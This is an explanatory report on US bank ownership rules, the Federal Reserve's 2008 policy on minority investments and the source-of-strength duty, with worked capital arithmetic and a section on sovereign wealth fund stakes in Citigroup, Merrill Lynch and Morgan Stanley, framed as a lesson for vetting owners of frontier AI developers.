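# Owner vetting and capital raising: the Federal Reserve's 2008 minority investment policy and what it implies for AI developers

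## Why bank owners need approval, and the capital shortage of 2007 and 2008

In the United States, a company needs the approval of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, before it takes control of a bank. The company then becomes a bank holding company. The Federal Reserve supervises it for as long as it controls the bank, and the law restricts its other business. The approval rule is a form of owner vetting, a legal requirement that an investor obtain approval before acquiring control of a firm or a large stake in it.

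Owner vetting can reduce the money a firm raises, because it leads some investors to buy fewer shares or none. This matters little while a bank is profitable, but between 2007 and 2010 many US banks badly needed money from new shareholders, and many of the investors who had it did not want to become bank holding companies. The Federal Reserve's *Policy Statement on Equity Investments in Banks and Bank Holding Companies*, dated 22 September 2008, loosened the tests of control so that such investors could hold larger stakes. Anyone planning to vet the owners of frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) can learn from how much money the old rules kept out and how much the new ones let in.

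### What bank capital is and how losses use it up

A bank's capital is the money its owners have invested plus the profits it has kept, according to *Capital (General)*, an explainer from OSFI, Canada's banking supervisor. It equals the bank's assets, such as loans and cash, minus its debts, which include customers' deposits. If a borrower defaults, the loan loses value but the bank still owes its depositors the full amount, so the whole loss comes out of capital. Once losses exceed capital, the bank cannot repay everyone. Regulators therefore set minimum capital levels, mainly so that banks can absorb losses but also to maintain public confidence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026).

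Money and Banking's *A Primer on Bank Capital* (2014) put the average US commercial bank's debt at $8 for each $1 of owners' money, compared with $0.80 to $2.50 for firms outside finance. At that ratio, a fall of about 11% in the value of a bank's assets wipes out the owners' money. For the other firms, the fall would have to be between 29% and 56%.

If a bank with $90 billion of assets, $80 billion of debts and $10 billion of capital loses $3 billion on mortgages, it is left with $87 billion of assets and $7 billion of capital. Its capital has fallen from 11.1% of assets to 8.0%. A bank can add capital by holding back profits or selling new shares, as the Bank of England's *What is capital?* notes, but a bank that is losing money has no profits to hold back. Selling $3 billion of new shares would restore the ratio to 11.1%. If nobody buys them, the bank can reach the same ratio by selling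 $24 billion of loans and securities and using the proceeds to pay off debts, which shrinks it to $63 billion of assets. It must therefore sell $8 of assets for every $1 of capital it failed to raise, assuming buyers pay full book value, which they don't in a crisis. If the bank can neither sell shares nor shrink fast enough, further losses make it fail.

Shrinking also hurts people outside the bank, because much of what a bank cuts is lending. This is why the public has an interest in banks finding shareholders, and why the Federal Reserve (2022) is concerned that poorly capitalized banks may have to shrink in bad times.

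Money put into a weak bank first makes its existing creditors safer, and shareholders benefit only from what is left over. Economists call this debt overhang, and Money and Banking gives it as one reason bank owners are reluctant to issue shares. A troubled bank would therefore probably raise less than it should even if anyone could own it, which matters when judging how much to blame the ownership rules.

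### Votes, dividends and conversion

Common shareholders receive whatever remains after the bank has paid everyone else, so they gain the most in good times and take losses first. The bank must pay preferred shareholders their dividends before it pays any to common shareholders, and the same order applies if the bank closes.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2021), a share of either kind is a voting security if it lets its holder help choose the directors or vote on the company's operations or other significant policies. A nonvoting share can still carry a vote on changes that would specifically harm it, such as issuing new securities that rank above it.

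Convertible preferred shares are harder to classify as voting or nonvoting. The holder collects the preferred dividend and can later exchange the shares for common stock on terms fixed in advance. An investor could in principle stay below the control threshold by holding nonvoting convertibles, then convert them when it wanted votes. To prevent this, the Federal Reserve counts such shares as voting shares from the outset if the holder can convert them at will or if they convert automatically after a period of time. It is more lenient with shares that can gain votes only after the investor has transferred them, for example in a widespread public offering.

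### What the law is for, and when an investor has control

The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 imposes duties on companies that control banks. According to the Federal Reserve, the act is meant to ensure that these companies have the financial strength, competence and integrity to run banks safely, and to keep banking separate from commerce.

The argument for vetting owners' strength and competence is mostly about incentives. A company that can steer a bank and collect the profits, while risking only what it paid for its shares, has a reason to gamble, and taxpayers may bear part of the loss. The Act therefore requires a controlling company to be ready to support the bank with more money and managers (the "source of strength" duty). An investor that wants to risk only its original investment must accept limited influence over the bank.

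The separation of banking from commerce can prevent investors from controlling a bank even if they would pass vetting. A private equity fund, which pools investors' money to buy large stakes in companies and sell them later, might have ample cash and a clean record but still be unable to control a bank because it also owns a chain of shops. The Federal Reserve observes that many minority investors in banks have commercial holdings that conflict with this separation.

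A company has control of a bank under the Act if it meets any one of three tests:

- it owns, controls or can vote 25% or more of any class of the bank's voting shares;
- it controls the election of a majority of the directors;
- the Federal Reserve finds, after notice and a chance for a hearing, that it exercises a "controlling influence" over management or policies.

The first two tests are clear-cut, and they were the only ones in 1956. Congress added the third in 1970 because a company could arrange an investment to avoid meeting either one and still direct the bank, as the Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020) recounts. Controlling influence means influence that is significant but less than absolute, and an investor can have it without being able to force any particular decision. A federal appeals court held in 1997 that control requires only "the mere potential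 for manipulation of a bank". The Federal Reserve decides each case by looking at the size of the stake, seats on the board, contracts that restrict management, business dealings between the investor and the bank, and whether another large shareholder could oppose the investor.

An investor with 12% of the votes therefore cannot look up its status and has to predict how officials will weigh its whole relationship with the bank.

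### The ladder of thresholds

A second law, the Change in Bank Control Act, has its own thresholds. The table compares the thresholds in both laws for an investor that does not already own a bank.

| Share of a class of voting stock | Bank Holding Company Act | Change in Bank Control Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 5% | Presumption of no control | No notice |
| 5% to 9.9% | Depends on the facts; before the crisis the Federal Reserve had generally not found control | No notice |
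| 10% to 24.9% | Depends on the facts | 60 days' prior notice in most cases |
| 25% or more | Control: a company needs approval and becomes a bank holding company | Notice from investors outside the other Act, such as individuals |

Under eCFR's *Transactions requiring prior notice*, the current text of the regulation, a 10% holder is presumed to have control if the bank's securities are registered under federal securities law, or if nobody else holds a larger share of the class. The investor may try to rebut that presumption. The 5% line is fixed for a company that already controls one bank, which needs approval before it buys more than 5% of the votes in another.

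In 2020 the Federal Reserve made it easier to predict when a mid-sized stake counts as control by publishing a schedule of presumptions, which investors in 2008 did not have. The schedule presumes control at 5%, 10% or 15% of the voting stock if the investor also has certain other ties to the bank. For instance, an investor with 5% of the votes is presumed to have control if its representatives fill a quarter or more of the board.

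The two sets of rules differ far more in what follows approval than in their ownership percentages. Scott Alvarez, then the Federal Reserve's general counsel, told the Senate banking committee in *Sovereign wealth funds* (2008) that the Change in Bank Control Act places no limits on an owner's other activities and brings no continuing supervision. The agency reviews the investor once, on matters such as competition, the bank's stability and the interests of depositors. Holding company status brings examinations, regular reports, capital requirements and restrictions on other business. Some of the banks and investors who commented on the 2020 rule described the Act's requirement as a one-time notice and holding company status as a permanent regulatory status.

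A bank investor's decision to stop at 24.9% is therefore evidence of how burdensome the status is, but poor evidence about vetting itself, which a legislature could adopt without the rest. Investors' behaviour in 2008 does not cleanly separate the two. Alvarez reported that most sovereign wealth funds (investment funds that governments own), like many hedge funds and private equity pools, had stayed below 10% and avoided both laws. They may have disliked even a one-time review, or they may have wanted to avoid being found to have a controlling influence, a risk that began at roughly 10%.

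### From a percentage to a cheque

A cap on ownership is a cap on money, and a little algebra gives the amount. Let E be the value of a bank's existing shares at the price at which it issues new ones, and let an investor pay K for new shares. At that price all the shares together are now worth E + K, so the investor owns

s = K / (E + K).

Multiplying out gives sE + sK = K, hence sE = K(1 − s), and the largest cheque that respects a cap of s is

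K = sE / (1 − s).

Suppose the bank in the earlier example, which needs $3 billion, has shares worth $6 billion on the market.

| Cap on one investor | Largest cheque, E = $6 billion | Largest cheque, E = $3 billion | Investors needed to raise $3 billion together, E = $6 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.9% | $309 million | $155 million | 7 |
| 9.9% | $659 million | $330 million | 4 |
| 24.9% | $1.99 billion | $995 million | 2 |

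A single investor can supply a bit over a fifth of the capital the bank needs with a stake under 10%, and about two-thirds with a stake just under 25%.

As the third column shows, the most that any one investor may contribute under a percentage cap is proportional to E, so it halves when the share price halves. Share prices tend to fall sharply when a bank has just announced the losses that make it need the money, so the cap allows fewer dollars from each investor when capital is scarce.

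Each investor can put in more if others invest too. If several investors together put in R, the total grows to E + R, and each may hold a fraction s of that larger amount. The number of investors needed is R / (s(E + R)), rounded up, as shown in the last column. However, seven investors may not be able to agree on a price in two weeks, and if they coordinate too closely, regulators may treat them as one.

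The formula assumes a single class of shares with equal votes. An investor at its voting cap can add nonvoting shares, up to any limit on total equity (voting and nonvoting shares combined). K has to buy new shares, because buying existing ones from another shareholder uses up the cap without raising money for the bank.

### How short of capital the banks were

US bank holding companies lost more than $8 billion in the last quarter of 2007, mainly on mortgages and securities built from them. They earned nearly $10 billion the next quarter, compared with $36.5 billion a year earlier. Donald Kohn, the Federal Reserve's vice chairman, reported these figures in *Condition of the banking system* (2008). He also reported that nonperforming assets (mostly loans on which borrowers had fallen behind) at the largest companies had risen from $37 billion to $81 billion in a year.

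Banks raised about $100 billion between August 2007 and late April 2008, according to Alvarez, and sovereign wealth funds supplied some $17 billion to commercial banking organizations. In June, Dugan (2008), whose agency supervised nationally chartered banks, counted over $100 billion raised since October by those banks' organizations alone. The two counts overlap, so they cannot be added together.

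Kohn (2008) testified in March that the large bank holding companies still held more capital than the rules required, although write-downs were putting pressure on their capital ratios and had made some more cautious about lending. But more losses were coming, and in June he urged banks to raise more capital and consider cutting dividends.

Forecasts of those losses kept growing. The International Monetary Fund's *Transcript of a Press Conference on the Global Financial Stability Report* (2008) shows that the IMF raised its estimate from $945 billion in April 2008 to around $1.4 trillion in October. The IMF also said that banks worldwide would need about $675 billion of additional capital over roughly five years, on top of more than $2 trillion of asset sales, to keep credit growing even modestly. By January 2009 the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2009) put the losses at $2.2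 trillion. These estimates cover losses on American assets held anywhere in the world, by banks and by others, so dividing the $100 billion by any of them would not give a coverage rate. They do suggest that the spring's fundraising, though large, addressed a much smaller problem than the one banks later faced.

The same January report found that banks had so far raised enough capital to offset their write-downs, but mainly because of government injections in the last quarter of 2008. Private investment had not kept pace with the write-downs. Ownership rules may explain this shortfall, but so may fear of further losses and debt overhang, which would have been present under any ownership law.

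### Timeline, November 2007 to March 2026

- November 2007: The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, agrees to invest in Citigroup.
- 22 September 2008: The Federal Reserve issues its policy statement on minority investments.
- October 2008: Congress creates the Troubled Asset Relief Program. The Treasury had planned to buy bad assets from banks but, as the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009) describes, turns to putting capital into them directly.
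- Fourth quarter of 2008: US commercial banks as a group lose money for the first time since the late 1980s, by the account of Duke (2009).
- 2 September 2009: The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and sells failed banks, sets special conditions for private investors who want to bid. They appear in the FDIC's *Statement of Policy on Qualifications for Failed Bank Acquisitions*.
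- 2 March 2020: The Federal Reserve publishes its tiered presumptions of control.
- 2023: Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic fail. Nonbank investors take part in the auctions, and the FDIC later concludes that its 2009 conditions may have limited their bids.
- March 2026: The FDIC's board announces the repeal of those conditions on the 19th, effective on the 23rd, as Orrick's *FDIC rescinds 2009 policy on failed bank acquisitions* (2026) reports.

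## What a controlling investor in a bank takes on

The firm that runs a private equity fund, its sponsor, raises money from limited partners such as pension funds and insurers. Each limited partner pledges a fixed sum, pays it in when the sponsor finds something to buy, and owes nothing more. After a set term, often about ten years, the sponsor has to sell what it bought and return the proceeds. The fund may own a dozen unrelated companies at once, and if one goes bankrupt, the fund loses only what it invested in that company.

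A company that controls a bank has to provide more money if the bank needs it, submit to examinations, keep its own debts low, give up most nonfinancial businesses and restrict the bank's dealings with those it keeps. The law firm Katten told clients in 2008 that companies had traditionally tried to avoid holding company status because of its regulation, examination and capital requirements. Another law firm's note from the same time, on the legal news site Mondaq, reported that many private equity funds had avoided banks for this reason. Neither firm measured how much investment banks lost as a result. The duties vary greatly in how much they constrain the company, and the best known, the duty to support the bank financially, has been the hardest to enforce.

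### The source-of-strength duty, 1933 to 2024

Under "double liability", shareholders of a failed national bank could once lose what they had paid for their shares and also owe up to the shares' face value. Congress repealed this rule in 1933, in the law that created deposit insurance, as Levitin (2024) recounts in *Samson's Toupée*, a legal history of the source-of-strength duty. The same law required some bank holding companies to keep a reserve of liquid assets if they wanted a permit to vote their bank shares. By 1954, only 18 of the 114 known holding companies had a permit.

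The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 closed that gap by requiring approval. Under the Act, the Federal Reserve must consider an applicant's financial and managerial resources, but no clause obliges a parent company to give its bank money. On Levitin's reading of the legislative history, Congress was worried about parents looting their banks and never discussed parents that failed to rescue them. The Federal Reserve nevertheless began turning down applicants it thought too weak to help a bank in trouble.

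One of these refusals led to the Supreme Court's *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System v. First Lincolnwood Corp.* (1978). Four people held 86% of the stock of a small Illinois bank and wanted to move their shares into a company they owned. The company would also take over the $3.7 million they had borrowed to buy control and repay it from the bank's dividends over 12 years. The company estimated that a joint tax return would save about $142,000 in the first year. The Federal Reserve refused because the bank had too little capital and its new parent would have too much debt to help it. The owners replied that they were only reorganizing their holdings and making nothing worse. The Supreme Court sided with the Federal Reserve, seven to two.

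In 1978, the Federal Reserve had no recognized power to make an existing parent pay, but it could ask a lot of an applicant. Between 1970 and 1975 it persuaded 397 applicants to add $788 million of capital, an average of about $2 million each. Justice Stevens objected in his dissent that the agency was using its power over approvals to get things it had no authority to order from bank owners generally.

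The continuing duty dates from 1984, when the Federal Reserve wrote into its regulations that a holding company "shall serve as a source of financial and managerial strength" to its banks. Early in 1987 it brought a case against Hawkeye Bancorp for refusing to put capital into a failing subsidiary, then dropped the case after the state closed the bank. In a policy statement that April, the Federal Reserve said a parent "should stand ready to use available resources to provide adequate capital funds" in times of stress. A parent that could help but refused would generally be committing an unsafe banking practice, breaching the regulation, or both. On paper, the Federal Reserve could now demand money from a parent at any time, up to everything the parent had.

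The Federal Reserve tried this with MCorp, the second-largest banking company in Texas, whose banks were losing heavily on property and energy loans. In October 1988 it demanded a plan to put all of MCorp's available assets into the weak banks. The following March, regulators declared 20 of MCorp's 25 banks insolvent, and MCorp went into bankruptcy. The bank failures were expected to cost the deposit insurance system about $2 billion, according to the Roanoke Times.

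The Federal Reserve lost the first appeal. In *MCorp Financial, Inc. v. Board of Governors Federal Reserve System*, Judge Davis (1990) held that the 1956 Act let the agency consider a parent company's resources when the company applied for approval, but did not let the agency order transfers later. The agency also relied on its power to stop unsafe practices. Davis rejected that argument. He reasoned that an unsafe practice is one that departs from accepted standards of prudence, and that a company that puts its assets into a failing subsidiary wastes its shareholders' money. Congress had written detailed limits on dealings between banks and their parents without mentioning capital injections. In a footnote, Davis said the Federal Reserve could possibly make support a condition of approval, as the regulator of savings institutions already did. If he was right, a promise an investor makes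 to win approval has a firmer legal basis than a duty the agency announces later.

The Supreme Court reversed him in 1991 because courts had no jurisdiction to halt the agency's proceedings midway, and the Fifth Circuit's *MCorp Financial, Inc. v. Board of Governors Federal Reserve System* (1992) then dismissed the case. No court had settled whether the duty was enforceable, but parents did pay while regulators still had something to threaten them with. By Levitin's account, the Federal Reserve ended its proceedings only after MCorp put more capital into its remaining banks. Regulators also got the parent of the Bank of New England to transfer about $500 million to its bank before the bank failed. The parent's bankruptcy trustee sued to recover the money and settled for $140 million, so the FDIC appears to have kept about $360 million.

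Congress meanwhile added narrower and clearer obligations. A 1990 law made it harder for a bankrupt parent to escape a written promise to maintain a bank's capital. Since 1991, a bank whose capital falls too low has had to submit a recovery plan, which regulators can accept only if the parent guarantees that the bank will carry it out. The guarantee covers the bank's shortfall or 5% of its total assets, whichever is smaller. A parent may refuse to give the guarantee, but it will then probably lose the bank.

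After the bank failures of 2008 and 2009, the FDIC sought money from the failed banks' parent companies. It claimed over $5 billion from IndyMac's parent and received $5.6 million, about a tenth of a cent on the dollar. It recovered $843.9 million from Washington Mutual's parent, but as a share of tax refunds, and neither side litigated the duty to maintain the bank's capital. Colonial's parent had signed an agreement in January 2009 to use its resources to help its bank meet capital requirements, but a bankruptcy judge found the promise to "assist" too vague. The FDIC settled for about $263 million in tax refunds and insurance money.

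Levitin concludes that a parent owes nothing for a failed bank unless it has signed a carefully drafted contract, though he cautions against reading too much into settlements. He discloses that he consulted for an investor in the debt of Silicon Valley Bank's parent, and such an investor gains if parents owe nothing. But he also argues that parents should be fully liable, which would hurt that investor.

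Section 616 of the Dodd-Frank Act (2010) put the duty into statute. As reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Source of strength*, it directs regulators to require every bank holding company to be a source of financial strength. The official text on govinfo defines that as the "ability" to provide financial assistance. The section also required the agencies to issue joint rules within about a year, but as of 2024 they had issued none. The FDIC filed no source-of-strength claim against Silicon Valley Bank's parent after the bank failed in 2023. Section 616 seems to have added little to what supervisors could already get through pressure in 1987.

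Even a duty to support the bank that is enforced only through regulatory pressure is difficult for a private equity fund. Once the sponsor has spent the money its limited partners committed, it cannot require them to contribute more. It can hold some commitments in reserve, or sell other companies early to raise cash. Towards the end of its life, the fund is supposed to return money to its investors, but the regulator wants it to keep some available for the bank.

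### What a possible $300 million call does to the required return

Suppose a fund pays $500 million for control of a bank with $6 billion of assets. Under the 1991 cap, its guarantee could cost it up to 5% of $6 billion, or $300 million. The fund plans to sell after five years and wants an average return of 15% a year, counting good and bad outcomes together. With no further liability, its expected sale proceeds must be

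$500 million × 1.15⁵ = $1,006 million.

If there is also a 20% chance that the investor has to pay the $300 million at the end of year five and loses all of it, the expected cost is 0.2 × $300 million = $60 million. The expected proceeds then have to rise to $1,066 million, a return of 16.3% a year on the original stake.

| Case | Expected sale proceeds needed | Return needed on the stake, per year |
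| --- | --- | --- |
| No further call | $1,006 million | 15.0% |
| 20% chance of a $300 million call in year 5 | $1,066 million | 16.3% |
| Same call, but in year 2 | $1,097 million | 17.0% |
| Call in year 5, with $300 million kept in government bonds at 3% | $1,321 million | 21.5% |

The last row assumes that the fund sets the $300 million aside from the start and that its investors want 15% on that money too. Keeping the cash ready then costs over four times as much as the expected loss. Strictly, investors shouldn't demand 15% on government bonds, but a sponsor whose clients judge it on the whole sum they have handed over may well behave as if they do. The figure for a sponsor that leaves the pledges with the limited partners until it needs them would be between 16.3% and 21.5%.

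If the bank's prospects don't improve to match, the fund can get its return only by paying less. The most it would pay falls from $500 million to about $470 million for the year-5 call without a reserve.

The 20% is invented, and the recoveries after 2008 suggest that a well-advised investor might have used a much lower figure for a bank that had already failed. At 2%, the required return is 15.1%. But a call would come in a banking crisis, when the fund's other companies are probably struggling too, and investors dislike losses at such times more than the average suggests. Even so, funds facing these numbers would more likely have asked for a discount than refused control altogether.

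### Examinations, borrowing limits and sister banks

Alvarez told the Senate that a holding company's regular reports to the Federal Reserve can cover its ownership, risk management and financial condition. Examiners can also look into its subsidiaries where that helps to protect the bank. A fund that promises its limited partners confidentiality and values its companies by its own methods would have to show a supervisor its partners' information and its valuation methods. This would take staff time and reduce the fund's privacy somewhat, but few funds would fail because of it.

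Limits on borrowing interfere more directly with how private equity makes money. Buyout funds usually borrow much of the purchase price and repay it from the acquired company's earnings, as the four owners in Lincolnwood planned to. The Federal Reserve has long disliked such debt because a parent that owes a lot can't help its bank and may take money out of it to pay lenders. eCFR's *Small Bank Holding Company and Savings and Loan Holding Company Policy Statement* makes an exception for small groups, now those with less than $3 billion of assets, but its terms are still tight for a fund. The buyer may borrow at most 75% of the price. It is to reduce its debt to 30% of its equity within 12 years and pay no dividends while its debt exceeds its equity.

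A fund that borrows the full 75% starts with three dollars of debt for each dollar of equity. It could go years without a dividend, and it may close before the 12-year target date. Large holding companies get less leeway on debt. The Dodd-Frank Act also requires minimum capital standards for parent companies to be at least as strict as those for banks.

A sponsor that buys more than one bank takes on another risk. Since 1989, banks under common control have been liable for the FDIC's losses on one another. The parent and its nonbank companies aren't directly liable, but covering those losses can make a healthy bank insolvent. If a sponsor controls two banks through separate funds, the limited partners of one fund could lose money because the other fund's bank failed. In ordinary buyouts, sponsors avoid this risk by keeping each company legally separate.

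### The ban on commerce and the limits on lending to affiliates

A bank holding company may own only a narrow set of other businesses, such as investment advice, securities brokerage and management consulting. Since 1999, a company that elects to become a "financial holding company" has also been able to own insurance and securities underwriting businesses and do a limited amount of merchant banking, which means buying stakes in ordinary companies for resale. A fund that controls truck makers and restaurant chains could not hold them under the basic list, and could hold them as merchant banking investments only within the limits on that activity.

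Suppose a $5 billion fund has put $4.5 billion into industrial companies and wants to spend the last $500 million on a bank. If it takes control of the bank and no exemption applies, it has to dispose of the industrial companies, which are nine-tenths of its portfolio. The fund can account for a possible call for $300 million in the price it pays for the bank's shares, but no discount would compensate for having to sell everything else it owns, so it won't make the investment.

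The limits on dealings between the bank and its affiliates (companies under the same control) are mild by comparison. Under section 23A of the Federal Reserve Act, a bank may lend at most 10% of its capital to any one affiliate and 20% to all of them together. If the bank in the example has $500 million of capital, it could lend $50 million to one of the fund's companies and $100 million to the whole portfolio. An affiliate that doesn't pledge cash or Treasury securities must post collateral worth 10% to 30% more than the loan. The bank may not buy an affiliate's bad assets, and section 23B requires arm's-length terms for any business between them.

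The Federal Reserve accused MCorp of making two of its banks, which later failed, lend an affiliate $63.7 million without security, the kind of loan the lending rules are meant to prevent. The 1990 appeal threw out the source-of-strength charges but not these. A fund that never meant to borrow from its own bank loses little under the lending rules, but it has to tell the bank about every company it controls and update the list with each deal.

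### Silo funds

Sponsors looked to silo funds as a way to buy a bank and keep their industrial companies. A silo fund is a separate fund that a sponsor creates to hold only the bank. It applies for approval, becomes the bank holding company and accepts the duties, while the sponsor's older funds continue as before.

The difficulty lies in the legal definition of a bank holding company, which covers a company that controls a bank and also any company that controls a bank holding company. Control can be direct, indirect or "through one or more other persons". It therefore passes up the chain:

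1. The silo controls the bank, so the silo is a bank holding company.
2. If the sponsor controls the silo, the sponsor is a bank holding company too.
3. If the sponsor also controls the older funds, then it controls their truck makers and restaurants, which a bank holding company may not do.

The outcome depends on the second step, in which regulators asked whether the sponsor and its other funds also controlled the bank. They asked because the sponsor normally chooses the silo's investments and the same few partners may run all the funds. The older funds may also have put money into the silo. Investors usually back a silo because of the sponsor's reputation and staff, and the more they rely on these, the harder it is to argue that the silo is independent.

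A silo also makes the source-of-strength problem worse. It has a duty to support the bank, but once it has paid for the bank, it has no other assets to support it with, unless its limited partners have pledged more than it has spent. In the earlier example, a regulator could reasonably ask for $300 million of uncalled pledges, which would bring back the cost the structure was supposed to contain.

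The Federal Reserve's September 2008 statement did not resolve any of this. *Noncontrolling Investments in Banking Organizations* (2008), published four days later on a blog for deal lawyers, listed silo funds and club deals as two arguably more important issues that the statement had left out. Because of these omissions, the post expressed doubt that much more private equity would flow into banks.

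### The case for making owners pay

Defenders of these duties argue that whoever takes the gains of control should also bear the losses, which can remove the incentive to gamble. Suppose an investor owns the whole bank and can make it take a bet with even odds of gaining $600 million or losing $1.1 billion. On average the bet loses $250 million. But an owner who can lose only a $500 million stake expects to gain $50 million (half of $600 million, minus half of $500 million), because the bank's creditors and the FDIC bear the rest of any loss. If the owner can also be called on for another $300 million, it expects to lose $100 million.

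Levitin would go further and make parent companies guarantee all their banks' debts. Lenders to the parent would then charge more when the bank took risks, and would notice some dangers that supervisors miss. He also points out that investors have put money into many businesses whose owners lacked full limited liability, including produce dealers, consumer lenders and, before 1933, banks.

Davis's complaint that support wastes the parent's assets is much weaker when the investor knew the terms before buying. A stronger objection is that the duty raises the price of capital when banks are short of it. In the example, the bank raises $30 million less today in return for a one-in-five chance of getting $300 million later. That trade may be good for the public in normal times but may have been bad in October 2008, when the bank might not have survived long enough to receive the later money.

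Levitin's examples also have limits that the 1987 policy statement lacked. Double liability stopped at the face value of the shares, and a consumer lender's owner is liable only for certain legal violations. An investor can estimate liabilities like these. The policy statement's "available resources" are much harder to price, and for a fund that could sell other companies, the phrase could cover almost any amount.

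None of this justifies the ban on commercial holdings, which has a separate rationale. Congress feared that a bank would become a captive lender to its owner's other businesses, which would weaken the bank and give those businesses cheap loans that their competitors couldn't get. The limits on affiliate lending address the same fear directly and burden an investor far less. They are an imperfect substitute because they depend on supervisors catching violations, as MCorp's alleged loans illustrate. Still, of all the duties, the ban did the most to exclude buyout funds, though it has the least to do with making owners bear their losses.

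### Whether approval or the continuing duties kept investors away

The law firms' notes attribute investors' reluctance to the duties that come with control. Mondaq's note said the "regulatory regime" had discouraged private equity, and Katten's list of what companies were avoiding does not include the approval process. The firms sell advice on staying below the control threshold, so they aren't neutral, but they knew what their clients complained about.

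The commitments investors signed are better evidence of their motives. Before 2008, many investors that wanted a sizeable minority stake gave the Federal Reserve passivity commitments, which were written promises not to try to direct the bank. According to Katten, these had become fairly standard. Investors promised not to seek a board seat or place their people in the bank's management. Investors who only wanted to avoid official scrutiny would hardly have negotiated with the regulator and given up influence over the bank. They seem to have been willing to deal with the Federal Reserve as long as they didn't become holding companies.

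The 397 applicants of the early 1970s sought approval, and added capital to get it, because holding company status brought them tax savings and room to expand. Owners whose main business was a bank had few other companies to give up. Neither the vetting nor the status deterred them, which also suggests that the requirements hurt private equity because they conflicted with a fund's other investments. Silo funds fit this explanation, since their sponsors offered to put one fund through approval and supervision if their other funds could stay out. However, the applicants are a selected group, and nobody counted the owners who looked at the requirements and never applied.

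Sovereign wealth funds fit this explanation less well, because most of them stayed below 10% of the votes and so avoided even the one-time review. But a rough estimate suggests that the review was cheap. If $500 million sits in government bonds at 3% for a 60-day notice period when it could be earning 15%, the investor gives up about $10 million, once. That is a sixth of the expected cost of the $300 million call, and trivial beside the forced sale of $4.5 billion of companies. In a crisis the delay can be worse than the lost return, because a bank that needs money this week can't wait 60 days. For a fund with time to spare, though, approval was probably a minor expense, and the duties that followed it were the reason to stay below 10%.

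## Sovereign wealth fund stakes in Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley

Between late November 2007 and mid-January 2008, six sovereign wealth funds agreed to invest about $31 billion in Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley, which were losing heavily on mortgages. None of the investments went through a formal bank ownership review first. Citigroup was then the only bank holding company of the three. Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley were investment banks, regulated mainly by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Morgan Stanley became a bank holding company in September 2008, the same month Merrill agreed to sell itself to Bank of America.

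| Investor and firm | Announced | Amount | Instrument | Annual payment | Largest stake | Governance rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority in Citigroup | 26 Nov 2007 | $7.5 billion | Units that must convert into common stock, March 2010 to September 2011 | 11% | 4.9% | No board seat, no role in management |
| China Investment Corporation in Morgan Stanley | 19 Dec 2007 | $5 billion, later $5.6 billion | Units that must convert on 17 August 2010 | 9% | 9.9% | No role in management |
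| Temasek (Singapore) in Merrill Lynch | 24 Dec 2007 | $4.4 billion, with an option on $600 million more | Common stock at $48 | Common dividend only | Under 10% | No control over management |
| GIC (Singapore) in Citigroup | 15 Jan 2008 | $6.88 billion | Preferred stock, convertible at the holder's choice | 7% | About 4% if converted | Passive |
| Kuwait Investment Authority in Citigroup | 15 Jan 2008 | $3 billion | Same as GIC | 7% | Under 5% | Passive |
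| Korea Investment Corporation and Kuwait Investment Authority in Merrill Lynch | Jan 2008 | $2 billion each | Preferred stock that must convert | 9% | Under 10% | Passive |

The Abu Dhabi terms come from Citigroup's *Citi to Sell $7.5 Billion of Equity Units to the Abu Dhabi* (2007), and GIC (2008) announced its own purchase. Xinhua's *China Investment Co to invest $5b in Morgan Stanley* (2007) reported the Chinese fund's statement, which gave the amount as $5 billion. China Law & Practice's *China Investment Corporation* (2008) lists the purchase at $5.6 billion, and Morgan Stanley's accounts record it as $5.58 billion. Alvarez told the Senate that Temasek had bought convertible preferred stock, but the term sheet Merrill filed, *Temasek Holdings* (2007), shows common stock.

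Abu Dhabi, GIC and Kuwait together invested $17.4 billion in Citigroup. Alvarez's total for sovereign investment in all commercial banking organizations is about the same, $17 billion, so almost all of that money went to Citigroup. Conclusions about how bank ownership rules affected these funds therefore rest mostly on one bank.

### How the stakes stayed outside review

Abu Dhabi's fund took a 4.9% stake in Citigroup, just under the Bank Holding Company Act's 5% line. It promised not to go higher and gave up any right to name a director. The cap seems to have limited the size of the investment. *Citi Reports Fourth Quarter Net Loss of $9.83 Billion* (2008) gives the quarter's loss as $1.99 a share, which implies about 4.94 billion shares. At $31.83 a share, the lowest price at which the fund's units could convert, the fund could have invested at most $8.1 billion under the cap, and it invested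 $7.5 billion.

Units that convert automatically count as voting shares from the start, so delaying conversion did not allow the fund to take a larger stake. The delay did keep the fund from voting for more than two years, which supported its claim to be passive.

At Morgan Stanley, the delay postponed the Federal Reserve's review until more than two and a half years after the firm received the money. When the Chinese fund's units came due in August 2010, Morgan Stanley was a bank holding company, so the fund needed permission. The Federal Reserve let it hold up to 10% of the votes (*Approval of proposal by China Investment Corporation*, 2010). The fund probably needed approval for a stake below 10% because it had taken over Huijin, the state company that controlled Bank of China, which had US branches.

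Taking control of a bank would have been even more burdensome for these funds than for most investors. The Bank Holding Company Act applies to companies, and the Federal Reserve has long held that a foreign government is not a company. Sovereign wealth funds are companies, however, because governments set them up as corporations. The Federal Reserve worked out this distinction when Italian state-owned banks applied to buy American ones. In 1982 it repeated that the Act did not cover the Italian government, and in 1988 it found that the Act did cover IRI, the state's holding corporation. If Abu Dhabi's fund had taken control of Citigroup, the fund would have become a bank holding company, but its government would not have.

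The restrictions would have reached well beyond the fund, though. Alvarez explained that the limits on lending to affiliates would also cover companies the same government controlled through its other funds. In 1988 the Federal Reserve had offered to exempt the industrial holdings of IRI and similar state companies from the ban on commerce, but only if their banks operated in the United States through branches rather than a US subsidiary bank. Citigroup owned a US bank, so a fund that controlled Citigroup couldn't have relied on that offer. Temasek, with large holdings in telecommunications and transport, would have faced the same kind of forced sale as a buyout fund.

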